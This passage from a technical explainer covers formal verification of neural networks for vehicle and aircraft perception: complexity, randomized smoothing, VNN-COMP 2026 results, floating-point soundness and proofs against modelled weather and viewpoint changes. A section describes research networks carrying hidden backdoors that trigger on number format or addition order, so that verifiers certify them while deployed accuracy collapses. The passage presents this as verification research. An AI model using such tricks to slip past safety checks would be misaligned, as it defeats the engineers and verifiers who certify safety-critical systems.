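and the result has to lie between 0 and ε. But at x = ½ the result is 0, which is allowed, so the unit does not do its job as printed. It is easy to replace. The expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) equals the smaller of x and 1 − x, so requiring it to be 0 leaves only x = 0 and x = 1. Sälzer and Lange repaired flaws in the original proof in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), and showed that the problem remains this hard for networks with one hidden layer.

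The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not determine how long a verifier will need for a particular network. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark of networks built from 100 such formulas, each with up to 100 variables. Four verifiers solved all of them, although trying every assignment of 100 variables would take about 10³⁰ steps. Still, engineers cannot assume that a method that worked on one version of a network will finish on the next. Proofs are also usually harder to find than counterexamples, because a single input can refute a property, while a proof must cover the whole input set.

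### Randomized smoothing

Another approach, randomized smoothing, uses only the network's outputs. It builds a new classifier that adds random noise to every pixel of an image, runs the network on the result, and repeats this many times with fresh noise. This smoothed classifier returns the label that the network gives most often.

If the original image changes slightly, most of the noisy copies it could produce remain about as likely as before, so the share of votes for each label can change only slightly. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter made this precise in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the winning label has a probability of at least p, where p is more than ½. Then the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every image within a distance of

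R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

This is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, so the change it allows per pixel depends on the size of the picture. If every pixel changes by the same amount, a distance of 0.58 allows about 13 brightness levels out of 255 in a picture of 128 pixels, but only about a third of one level in the full TaxiNet picture, which has 216,000 values. A single value could change by 0.58 if all the others stayed the same.

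Engineers cannot calculate p exactly, so they estimate a lower limit for it from the votes. At a confidence level of 99.9%, the procedure has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of issuing a false certificate for a given image. The 99.9% refers to the random sampling of the noise, not to the probability that the label is right. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, the lower limit on p is about 0.99993, so R cannot exceed about 3.8σ. More noise would increase R, but it would also make the images harder to recognise.

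The method's main advantage is that it works on networks of any size and with any kind of unit. However, the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, so the vehicle would have to run the vote on its own computer. Voting over 1,000 copies of each image, at ten images a second, means running the network 10,000 times a second. A verifier's proof applies to the original network and adds no computation during operation.

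### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The best evidence on how large a network exact proofs can cover comes from VNN-COMP, a competition for verifiers held every year since 2020. Each instance in the competition consists of one network, one property and a time limit. Researchers propose benchmarks, which are sets of related instances whose time limits should total no more than six hours. The organisers run every verifier on rented machines of equal cost. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, no answer earns zero, and a wrong answer loses 150.

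In 2026, the main part of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. α,β-CROWN won, solving 3,164 instances, or 94%. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code, came second with 3,108. α,β-CROWN had also won the year before, for which *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 16 main benchmarks.

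An instance counts as solved if the verifier either proves the property or finds a counterexample. The winner solved 3,164 instances, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, and it proved 59% of all the properties it was given. Almost a third of all instances came from one benchmark of tiny networks with 30 inputs each, and the winner solved all of these. It solved 91% of the remaining instances.

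The original ACAS Xu proofs took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three programs settled all 186 combinations of network and property, including φ₇, with less than two minutes for each. Branch-and-bound accounts for much of this improvement. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic competition entry, looks for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation without splitting. It proved 54 of the ACAS Xu properties, while the three leading programs each proved 139. Across the main competition, it completed 544 proofs, about a quarter of the winner's total, though it ran without a graphics card.

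The benchmarks closest to perception give a more mixed picture. The following results are those of α,β-CROWN:

| Network | Instances | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, 138 million parameters, photographs of 224 × 224 pixels | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Reduced YOLO object detector, 52 × 52 pixels | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| TinyImageNet classifier, 3.6 million parameters | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
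| CIFAR-100 classifiers, 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, 32 × 32 pixels | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers, about 70,000 parameters, 32 × 32 pixels | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers, 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, up to 64 × 64 pixels | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The traffic-sign result is the most discouraging for road safety. The best of these networks correctly classifies 96% of the test images of German signs, but no program proved any of the 45 robustness properties, and the winning program found counterexamples to 36 of them. These networks round many of their internal values to plus or minus one, which makes them small and fast but produces sudden jumps that bound propagation handles badly. The 45 properties are a small sample because they come from only three test images per network.

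The YOLO benchmark is closer to what a car needs, because the network must find objects as well as name them. To make proofs possible, the benchmark replaces the main body of the detector with a much smaller one. The property to be proved is that at least one box still identifies the same object with enough confidence after the image changes. A network can satisfy this property and still report objects that are not there, which could make a car brake unnecessarily.

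Vision transformers, a type of network common in image recognition, usually have millions of parameters. The two in the competition have about 70,000 and classify only around 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Another program, ACT, reported proving all 200 of their properties in about a second each. However, the benchmark's designers had removed the properties for which they could find counterexamples, so the benchmark would be unlikely to expose properties wrongly reported as proved.

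The CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer benchmarks also exclude some instances, in their case images that basic bound propagation could already handle. Their percentages therefore measure how well verifiers perform on difficult cases, not how often a proof would succeed on an ordinary image.

### Why 138 million parameters can be easier than 70,000

How hard a property is to prove depends heavily on the input set, which is one reason α,β-CROWN proved every property of VGG-16 but only 62% of those of the much smaller transformers. Suppose that in the example network x₁ ranges only from 0.5 to 0.7 and x₂ from −0.1 to 0.1. Both sums then stay between 0.4 and 0.8, so both ReLUs are always on and y is exactly 2x₁. Linear bounds give the true maximum of 1.4 without any splitting. A large network on a small input set can be almost as easy to verify, because most of its ReLUs are stable.

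The VGG-16 properties range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. Ladner and colleagues do not state how much each value may change, so readers cannot tell from the result how much disturbance the network tolerates. α,β-CROWN proved 15 of the 18 properties in less than half a minute each, but the other three took about 18 minutes each. Another benchmark has only two inputs but includes networks of up to 67 million parameters, and five programs solved all of its instances.

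The Relusplitter benchmark directly tests the effect of unstable ReLUs by rewriting a network so that more of its ReLUs are unstable but its outputs stay the same. This makes the same property harder to prove. The two leading programs still solved all 120 instances, while SuperSimple solved 52.

Most input sets around photographs in these benchmarks are tiny. For the transformers, each pixel may change by 1/255, a single brightness level. One camera-motion benchmark considers movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. The industrial taxiing network has more than two million parameters, well within the range of network sizes in the competition, but the obstacle is proving a property for an input set large enough to matter on a taxiway.

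Time is another limit. Many proofs for TinyImageNet images took 20 to 40 seconds on a machine with a powerful graphics card. An aircraft could not run such a proof on each camera image as it arrives, so engineers have to run the proofs during development, on images chosen in advance.

### Training a network to be provable

Engineers can make proofs easier by changing the network. In certified training, the training program calculates bounds on the network's outputs for a small set of inputs around each training image. If the bounds allow a wrong label, the program adjusts the weights to tighten the bounds. Networks trained this way are usually less accurate.

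Ladner and colleagues report results for six networks trained in this way, each tested on 10,000 images. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classified correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved local robustness at the given distance. The program had a time limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

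| Images and distance | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

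Networks trained without regard for proofs can exceed 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Training for a distance of 2/255 therefore lowers ordinary accuracy by more than ten percentage points, and training for 8/255 lowers it by nearly forty. A distance of 8/255 still does not cover an image whose pixels brighten by ten levels when the sun comes out. A perception network that is wrong on two images out of five would be unacceptable on most vehicles, even if its stability on the rest had been proved.

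Certified accuracy is lower than ordinary accuracy for two reasons. On some images the network is right, but a small change to the image makes it wrong. On others, the verifier ran out of time. The standard network at 2/255 is proven correct and robust on 66.04% of the test images, and the true figure could be as high as 72.62% if every unfinished proof would have succeeded. For the wide network, the range is 60.28% to 74.61%, so it may be more robust than the standard network despite its lower certified accuracy.

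Better verifiers could narrow these ranges, but this would take more computing time. Across the six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 proof attempts timed out, using about 35 days of computing without producing an answer. On a benchmark of 60 instances from these networks, deliberately chosen to include many of the slowest, α,β-CROWN settled 38.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and whose labels are provably stable. It depends on the test images as much as ordinary accuracy does, so it is not the probability that the network will be safe on the next image. If fog changes what the camera sees, the 66% figure no longer applies, and the share for the new images could be far lower.

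## Whether the proof holds for the program that is deployed

Most verifiers reason about a network that calculates with real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. The computer in a vehicle runs a program that rounds almost every intermediate result. The verifier is also a program, with its own rounding and bugs. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier theoretically sound if its proofs hold for the real-number network, and practically sound if they hold for the program on its actual hardware. They know of no verifier that is practically sound in general.

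### From the mathematical network to the program

Let f(x) be the correct label's lead over its closest rival in the real-number network, and r(x) the same lead in the deployed program. Suppose a verifier proves that f(x) is at least m for every image x in the input set X, and engineers know that r(x) and f(x) never differ by more than δ on X. Then

r(x) ≥ f(x) − δ ≥ m − δ

and the program gives the right label whenever m is larger than δ. Carrying the proof over to the vehicle therefore requires several premises:

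- The verifier's code is correct, including its own rounding.
- The program uses the same weights and the same image preprocessing as the network in the proof.
- The limit δ is valid for the processor, software library and number format on the vehicle.
- The proved lead m is larger than δ.

A standard robustness proof establishes only that the lead is never negative, so the last premise can fail even when δ is tiny. Many verifiers compute a lower bound on the lead during the proof, and engineers could use that bound as m.

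### Why the order of a sum matters

A computer that keeps three significant digits can store 1000, 1010 and 1020, but nothing in between. Suppose it adds 1000, 3, 3, 4 and −1000, whose true sum is 10. Working from left to right, it rounds 1003 to 1000, loses the second 3 and the 4 in the same way, and gets 0. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 10, then 1010, then 10 again, without any rounding.

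Real computers have the same problem, though they keep more digits. The common 32-bit floating-point format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Just above 16,777,216 (2²⁴), it can store only every second whole number, so 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0. In the 64-bit format, the same calculation gives 1.

A neuron may add thousands of terms, and a graphics processor divides this work among many small units. The order of addition depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of images in a batch, and can change between runs.

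Carefully written verifiers already allow for their own rounding by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. On the three-digit computer, a verifier that adds from left to right computes limits of 0 and 30, which cover both results. But if it adds the small numbers first, nothing needs rounding, both limits are exactly 10, and it could prove that the sum is at least 5. That holds for the mathematical sum but not for a program that adds from left to right. Szász and colleagues prove that such cases exist in standard floating-point arithmetic, whichever fixed rounding rule the computer uses. Unlimited precision would not help, because the verifier would still compute 10.

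### Attacks on verified networks

Rounding errors in ordinary networks are usually too small to matter unless two labels have almost equal scores, but researchers have shown that an attacker can do much more with them. Jia and Rinard published an early attack in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021). According to Szász and colleagues, this attack works only if the verifier and the deployed program use different numerical precision.

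In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and colleagues designed a network that triggers numerical errors in the general-purpose solvers some verifiers rely on. Szász and colleagues tried this network on eight verifier configurations, and it fooled three. They explain that only verifiers that use some form of optimisation are vulnerable to it.

Szász and colleagues then built networks that exploit the deployed program's arithmetic instead. They started with a network that classifies handwritten digits with 98.11% accuracy and added a detector neuron whose inputs are always 1, so that it adds up its weights. The total depends on the number format or the order of addition, not on the image. An unexpected total activates a backdoor, a hidden part of the network that changes its output.

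One of these networks reads digits normally in 64-bit arithmetic, but its accuracy falls to 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another network's accuracy depends on the order in which numbers are added. On a graphics processor running the widely used PyTorch library, it was 0.11% when the network processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten together.

The researchers ran ten configurations of eight verifiers on 100 test images. The "easy", "harder" and "hardest" backdoors in the table all depend on the order of addition, but differ in how likely a verifier is to cover the order that triggers the backdoor by chance.

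| Backdoor | Where it became active | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | one of two formats | 10 of 10 |
| Order, easy | 5 of 8 environments | 0 of 10 |
| Order, harder | 1 of 8 environments | 6 of 10 |
| Order, hardest | 0 of 8 environments | 10 of 10 |

The hardest backdoor is the weakest evidence against the verifiers because it never became active. Szász and colleagues reply that a verifier should cover every order of operations a complex computer might use, since nobody can easily list them all. An engineer who has fixed the order on the vehicle could reasonably disagree. The number-format backdoor and the harder order backdoor are more serious, since both made a network useless in a realistic environment while verifiers certified it as robust. Four verifier configurations did detect the harder order backdoor, but Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck.

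These networks are deliberately sabotaged, so they matter most when a manufacturer buys a network from an outside supplier. An engineer who inspected the weights might notice a weight of 16.8 million, but a proof of robustness gives no reason to look. Work by Shanmugavelu and colleagues (2025), which Szász and colleagues cite, is more relevant to the risk of accidents. It showed that changing the order of operations can be enough to make a classifier fail on some inputs.

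### Errors in the verifiers

A verifier can also be wrong about the real-number network. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen et al., 2024) describes a case from the 2023 verification competition. The verifier Marabou reported proofs for every property in the vision transformer benchmark, and no competitor could find a counterexample. The organisers later found the result unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver. In 2026, ACT also reported proofs for every property in this benchmark. Its result may be correct, but the lack of a counterexample from any other verifier is weak evidence for that.

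A claimed counterexample is easier to check, since anyone can run the network on it, but rounding causes problems here too. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the specification by up to a small fixed tolerance. For example, the output of the neuron max(0, 3a − b) never exceeds 0.1 if a is at most 0.3 and b is at least 0.8. If a = 0.3001 is within the tolerance, the output can reach 0.1003, and the organisers would have to accept both a correct proof of the 0.1 bound and a "counterexample" to it.

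For this reason, the 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to lie exactly in the input set. According to Ladner and colleagues, the organisers run the network on this input on an ordinary processor, using a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. If the output violates the property, the counterexample is valid, and any verifier that claimed a proof is penalised for a wrong answer. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the verifier that submitted the counterexample still earns full points, but a verifier that claimed a proof is not penalised.

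Two contradictory answers can therefore both earn points in a borderline case. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, because ONNX Runtime also rounds, and a different version could give a different result. The check also shows only what happens in ONNX Runtime, which may not be the program running on the vehicle.

Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong in the main competition:

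| Verifier | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples | Instances solved |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 |
| nnenum | 58 | 1,378 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,551 |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 559 |
| CORA | 1 | 1,776 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck, PyRAT, Bright, NNV, n2v | 0 | 1,677 to 3,108 |

These counts include cases in which a verifier correctly reported a violation but failed to supply a valid counterexample, so they do not measure how many proofs were false. Agate's developer describes it as unfinished and attributes its errors to a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. Without Agate, 180 errors remain. NeuralSAT and nnenum made 140 of them on a single benchmark of small sentence classifiers, so a few repeated faults seem more likely than many separate ones.

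The counts could also be too low, because on most benchmarks a false proof is detected only if another verifier finds a counterexample. None of Vibecheck's 1,947 proofs was found to be false, which is impressive for a program written largely by a coding assistant, but some could still be wrong.

### Benchmarks with planted counterexamples

Zhou and colleagues address this problem by building networks with a known counterexample. They take an input with a known label, choose a random point near the edge of the permitted set around it, and assign that point a wrong label. The network then has to learn two conflicting tasks, misclassifying the chosen point and resisting the usual counterexample searches everywhere else in the set.

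They limit how strongly the network prefers the wrong label at the planted counterexample, because a strong preference makes the counterexample easier to find. After training, they discard any case where a stronger search finds it. They also include inputs without a planted counterexample, so that developers cannot assume that every property is false.

Zhou and colleagues built 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples to test verifiers. Any verifier that reports a proof for one of these cases must be wrong, even if no other program can find the counterexample. They found bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT with these networks.

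The 2026 competition included a version of the benchmark with two networks and 60 properties. SuperSimple, which searches with a standard method, found none of the counterexamples, while Vibecheck found 39 and α,β-CROWN found 45. NeuralSAT gave eight incorrect or incomplete answers, and α,β-CROWN, whose team had proposed the benchmark, gave one. α,β-CROWN solved 59 properties and Vibecheck solved 53, but α,β-CROWN ranked below Vibecheck on this benchmark because of that one answer.

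Testing a verifier on planted counterexamples can expose bugs, but passing doesn't prove the verifier correct. A verifier that always returned "unknown" would pass, and one that handled these synthetic cases correctly could still fail on a network with a different kind of layer.

### Checking the proof and the arithmetic

If the verifier writes out its proof, a separate program can check it, and engineers then have to trust that checker instead of the much larger verifier. For the small network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), a proof of y ≤ 2.5 could list the three parts into which the verifier divided the inputs and the inequalities that prove the bound in each. Where only the first ReLU is on, y equals x₁ + x₂, so adding x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1 gives y ≤ 2. A checker that only adds inequalities can be short and use exact fractions.

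Such proofs can become very long because a difficult property may need a great many parts. Zhou and colleagues also point out that each existing proof-producing verifier is tied to one underlying verifier, so it cannot test most others. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. Even a correctly checked proof about the real-number network does not cover rounding in the vehicle's computer.

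A verifier can account for that rounding by imitating the deployed program's arithmetic. Szász and colleagues show that bound propagation is practically sound if the program always adds in the same order and the verifier uses the program's order, number format and rounding rule. Engineers would then have to treat a new software library, or even a new batch size, as a change that could invalidate the proof.

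Some verifiers offer more limited protection. In the 2025 competition report by Kaulen and colleagues, PyRAT's developers ran it on a machine without a GPU and claimed floating-point soundness. In 2026, they ran it on a machine with a GPU and restricted the claim to CPUs.

If the order is unknown, finding the one that gives the lowest result may be extremely slow, and Szász and colleagues suspect that the problem is NP-hard. Simply adding the largest numbers first does not always work. However, a standard result in numerical analysis gives a rougher limit that holds for every order. For n terms, the computed sum differs from the true one by at most about

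(n − 1) × u × (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|)

where u is the largest relative error from rounding once. On the three-digit computer, u is 0.005 and the limit for the five terms is about 40, so it covers the wrong result of 0. In 32-bit arithmetic, u is about 0.00000006. For a neuron that adds 1,000 terms whose sizes total 10, the limit is about 0.0006. A verifier could add this allowance at every neuron and would then reject detectors that depend on huge weights cancelling out. But later layers can magnify the allowances, so a deep network may need a larger lead than the verifier can prove.

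Another approach is to make the arithmetic exact by using whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order as long as the total does not exceed the largest number the computer can store. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which represents fractions as scaled whole numbers, as a promising route to practically sound verification because engineers can bound its rounding error.

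Converting a network to this format changes its weights, so a proof about the original does not automatically apply to the converted version. Engineers have to bound the difference between the two networks or verify the converted one directly. This can be hard because rounding inside the network creates sudden jumps, as it does in the traffic-sign classifiers that no verifier in the competition could prove robust.

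## Proofs against modelled changes in weather, viewpoint and scene

A proof about independent pixel noise doesn't cover most of the changes that occur on a taxiway, such as the sun coming out, the camera tilting or fog drifting in. These events change thousands of pixels in a coordinated way, so engineers can describe each event with a few parameters and write a function that turns parameter values into an image. The input set X then contains every image the function can produce. Researchers call these changes semantic perturbations because they concern the scene rather than individual pixels.

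The neuron max(0, 3a − b), where a and b are the brightness of two pixels, shows why this helps. Noise might change each pixel by up to 0.04, or about ten brightness levels out of 255. In that case 3a − b can rise by 0.16, because a may go up while b goes down. If the sun brightens both pixels by the same amount, up to 0.04, then 3a − b rises by at most 0.08. A network may therefore be provably safe when sunlight brightens its input by up to ten levels, even if it is not provably safe against noise of the same size.

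Several changes have simple formulas. If x is the original image, c a shade of grey and t the strength of the change, they are:

- brightness: x + t
- uniform haze: (1 − t)x + tc
- blur: (1 − t)x + t·b(x), where b(x) is a fully blurred copy of x

Each formula is linear in t, so engineers can add it to the network as an extra first layer. The verifier then has a single input, t, however many pixels the image has.

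### Rotating and shifting a photograph

Rotation is harder to verify. Each pixel in the rotated image takes its value from a point in the original that usually falls between pixels, so the program has to interpolate. If the point lies 30% of the way from asphalt with a brightness of 40 to paint with a brightness of 200, the new pixel gets 40 + 0.3 × 160 = 88. As the angle grows, each pixel's brightness follows its own irregular curve. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) gives this as the reason geometric changes are intrinsically much harder to verify than pixel noise.

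DeepG, a method that Balunović and colleagues published in 2019, encloses each pixel's curve between two straight lines. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, describe how it finds the lower line:

1. Compute the pixel's value at a few sample angles and fit a line as closely as possible beneath these values.
2. Calculate a limit L on how fast the gap between the curve and the line can change.
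3. Divide the range of angles into pieces, measure the gap at the middle of each piece, and subtract L times half the piece's width. The lowest result is the amount by which the line has to move to be valid everywhere.

Suppose a pixel's value is θ² for θ between 0 and 1, and the method samples only the two ends. The fitted line is θ, which is too high to be a lower bound between the ends. At θ = 0.5, the line is at 0.5 and the curve is at 0.25. Here L is 1. The method lowers the line by 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 with a single piece, and by 0.36 with four pieces. Lowering it by 0.25 would be enough, so both lines are valid, but the one from four pieces is tighter. Once every pixel has a lower and an upper line, ordinary bound propagation can bound the network's outputs.

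Cohen and colleagues at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA rewrote these steps so that a graphics processor can handle all pixels together. They call the result Super-DeepG. The table gives their results on the first 100 test images of each collection.

| Images and change | Correct without the change | Proved correct throughout | DeepG, time per image | Super-DeepG, time per image |
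|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, rotation up to 30° either way | 98 | 98 | 211 s | 0.4 s |
| Handwritten digits, shift up to 1 pixel in each direction | 99 | 98 | 461 s | 1.3 s |
| Small colour photographs, rotation up to 10° either way | 74 | 65 | 2,390 s | 7.6 s |

Part of the speedup comes from the hardware, because DeepG cannot use a graphics processor. The second row is most relevant to the white line on the taxiway. A one-pixel shift of that line was too large for a useful proof against independent noise. With the shift as a parameter, the proof succeeded for nearly every digit.

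The method also works on a larger network from the 2024 verification competition, which classifies photographs into 200 classes and had no special training for rotation. Cohen and colleagues proved the network correct on 18 of 100 images for all rotations within ±5°, in under four seconds per image. Their eventual goal is runway detection during landing, but so far they have verified only classifiers, and they name object detection as the next step. *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (2021) had already extended DeepG from pictures to three-dimensional point clouds, such as those a lidar produces.

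Rotating a photograph is a good model of a camera that rolls about its optical axis, but not of one that changes position. If the camera moves half a metre sideways, a nearby cone shifts further across the picture than a distant hangar, and ground missing from the original photograph comes into view. Modelling this requires a three-dimensional description of the scene.

### A camera made of equations

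In the pinhole camera, the simplest camera model, a point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears at a distance from the picture's centre proportional to X/Z. For a runway edge 20 m to the side, X/Z is 0.02 from 1,000 m away and 0.04 from 500 m away, so the runway widens in the picture as the aircraft approaches.

Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, turned this model into a ReLU network whose weights they calculated by hand. The scene consists of the two long edges of a runway 40 m wide and 3,000 m long, and the picture has 16 × 16 pixels that are either black or white. A pixel is white if a runway edge crosses one of its four sides. The standard test for whether two line segments cross compares the signs of certain numbers, and ReLUs can do this exactly:

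a and b have the same sign when |a + b| = |a| + |b|, and |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a)

No ReLU network can compute division by Z exactly. Santa Cruz and Shoukry avoid the division by describing the aircraft's position by where the ends of the runway edge appear in the picture, instead of in metres. The resulting camera network needs 68 ReLUs per pixel for each edge, or about 35,000 in all. The landing controller that receives its pictures has only 256.

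Santa Cruz and Shoukry divided the possible positions into 4,096 regions and used a verifier to bound how much the controller's output can vary within each one. This took an average of 76 seconds per region, and they report that the controller was safe. However, they checked only that the aircraft avoids one unsafe region, around a height of 200 m with the nose pitched by 57 degrees, during two seconds of flight (20 steps of 0.1 seconds). The pictures contain no clouds, shadows or tyre marks, and the researchers acknowledge that their camera model cannot represent noise.

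The competition's camera-motion benchmark, MetaRoom, uses ranges of about 0.00001 m for movement and 0.00025 degrees for rotation, which indicates the scale on which verifiers work. Covering a single degree would take thousands of these ranges. This is feasible for one angle, since Super-DeepG also divides its ten-degree range into hundreds of pieces. But a freely moving camera can move in three directions and rotate about three axes. If each of these six needed 250 pieces, there would be about 2 × 10¹⁴ combinations to check.

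### A learned generator in front of the network

Snow on a road sign and worn paint on a taxiway have no convenient equations. Researchers therefore train a second neural network, a generator G, to produce such images from examples. It takes a state s, such as the aircraft's position, and a short list z of latent variables, which are numbers that the training program learns to use for whatever else varies between pictures. The engineers then feed the generator's picture into the perception network f:

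h(s, z) = f(G(s, z))

The combination h is also a neural network, but it has only a handful of inputs instead of thousands of pixels. A verifier can divide the range of each input into pieces, much as with ACAS Xu.

Researchers disagree about whether a learned generator is a good substitute for a camera. Santa Cruz and Shoukry object that engineers can test a generator only on samples, which doesn't guarantee that it matches the real camera. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* argues that an exact geometric mapping often does not exist for complicated real scenes. Both objections are fair, because the hand-built camera model is exact for a scene of two white lines, while the generator approximates a richer one. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) calls the generator approach the state of the art but notes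 that there is still no established way to model the range of images a deployed system might see.

### Learned fog and sheared digits

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, start from a photograph x instead of a position. Their generator, part of a model called a conditional variational autoencoder, learns from pairs of original and altered images. For each photograph, it defines the set

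S(x) = {G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ}

where μ(x) and σ(x) are the average and the spread of the latent variables for that photograph. For fog, the set is centred on a typical amount of fog, and a larger δ admits more variation around it.

Such generators usually end in a layer of S-shaped functions, one for each pixel value, which most verifiers handle poorly. Wu and colleagues first enclose each S-curve between two straight lines. If the verifier finds a counterexample that fits the lines but not the actual curves, they bend the lines to exclude it and try again. For fog, this raised the average δ they could prove by roughly 5 to 12%, compared with keeping the original lines.

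They tested small classifiers on handwritten digits and small colour photographs, using 100 correctly classified images for each kind of change and a limit of 20 minutes per image. The table shows for how many images they proved that the label stays correct on the whole set.

| Images and change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Digits, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
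| Digits, shear (slanting) | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Photographs, brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| Photographs, blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| Photographs, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

The fog figures are less encouraging than they first look, because δ has no unit that a pilot or driver could use, such as metres of visibility. The generator has eight latent variables, which the method treats as normally distributed. Even if δ limits each variable separately, the reading that admits the most draws, δ = 0.5 admits only about one random draw in 2,200. The share of fog images admitted could be larger if some variables hardly affect the picture.

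The fog is also artificial, despite the paper's title. Wu and colleagues made all their altered images with image-processing software, so the generator learned to imitate that software rather than real weather.

Another of their experiments better shows the value of proofs. They trained four digit classifiers by different methods and tested them on slanted digits from the generator. Two of the classifiers had almost the same accuracy on these digits, 78.7% and 79.5%. But at δ = 0.1, the verifier proved the first robust on only 37.0% of 500 images and the second on 73.8%. Testing on sample images would have made the two seem about equally good. A classifier trained to handle slanting did best, with 96.5% accuracy and 86.6% of the images proved robust.

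The slanted digits became a competition benchmark. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) describes it as covering robustness to real-world distribution shifts, but digits slanted by a computer are very different from a runway in bad weather. Ladner and colleagues report that the benchmark was still in use in 2026. They also report a new file format that lets one property refer to several networks, so engineers can now state such problems without merging the generator and the classifier by hand.

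### The taxiing controller on generated images

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, by Sydney Katz and colleagues at Stanford, is the generator study closest to a real vehicle. They verified Julian and colleagues' 128-pixel taxiing network. Their 10,000 training images came from a flight simulator and showed a 200-metre stretch of one runway, viewed from up to 11 m either side of the centre line and at headings up to 30 degrees either way.

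They trained the generator in a generative adversarial network (GAN), where a second network learns to distinguish generated images from training images and the generator learns to produce images that the second network classifies as training images. This generator was too complex for their verifier, so they trained a simpler ReLU network to reproduce its images. The simpler network's inputs are the cross-track position p, the heading error θ and two latent variables meant to capture differences along the runway, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view.

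The proof has three steps:

1. Divide all combinations of p and θ into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, use a verifier to find the lowest and highest steering angles that the network can produce on any generated image.
3. Use the equations of motion to find every cell that the aircraft could reach in the next time step, and repeat.

The third step always overestimates which cells the aircraft can reach, so a cell marked safe is safe for the generated images. Sydney Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the 20-metre-wide runway from any position on it if its heading error is reasonably small. If the heading error starts below 10 degrees, the aircraft is close to the centre after 16 seconds and stays there. The result was inconclusive for positions near the edge with the nose pointing outwards. The team had to exclude the outer fifth of each latent variable's range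 because the generator often drew faulty pictures there.

This proof covers the aircraft's motion, not just a single network output, and allows for the worst possible sequence of generated images. However, Julian and colleagues found small image disturbances that can make the same network steer the aircraft off the runway. Both results can hold because the generator does not produce those disturbed images.

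### From generated images to fog

A manufacturer might use a proof of this kind to argue that its network is safe in fog:

1. The network f is correct on G(s, z) for every permitted state s and latent value z.
2. Every image that the camera takes in fog equals G(s, z) for the aircraft's true state s and some permitted z.
3. So f is correct in fog.

The conclusion follows from the two premises, but a verifier proves only the first. The second, which can be called the coverage premise, is a claim about the world.

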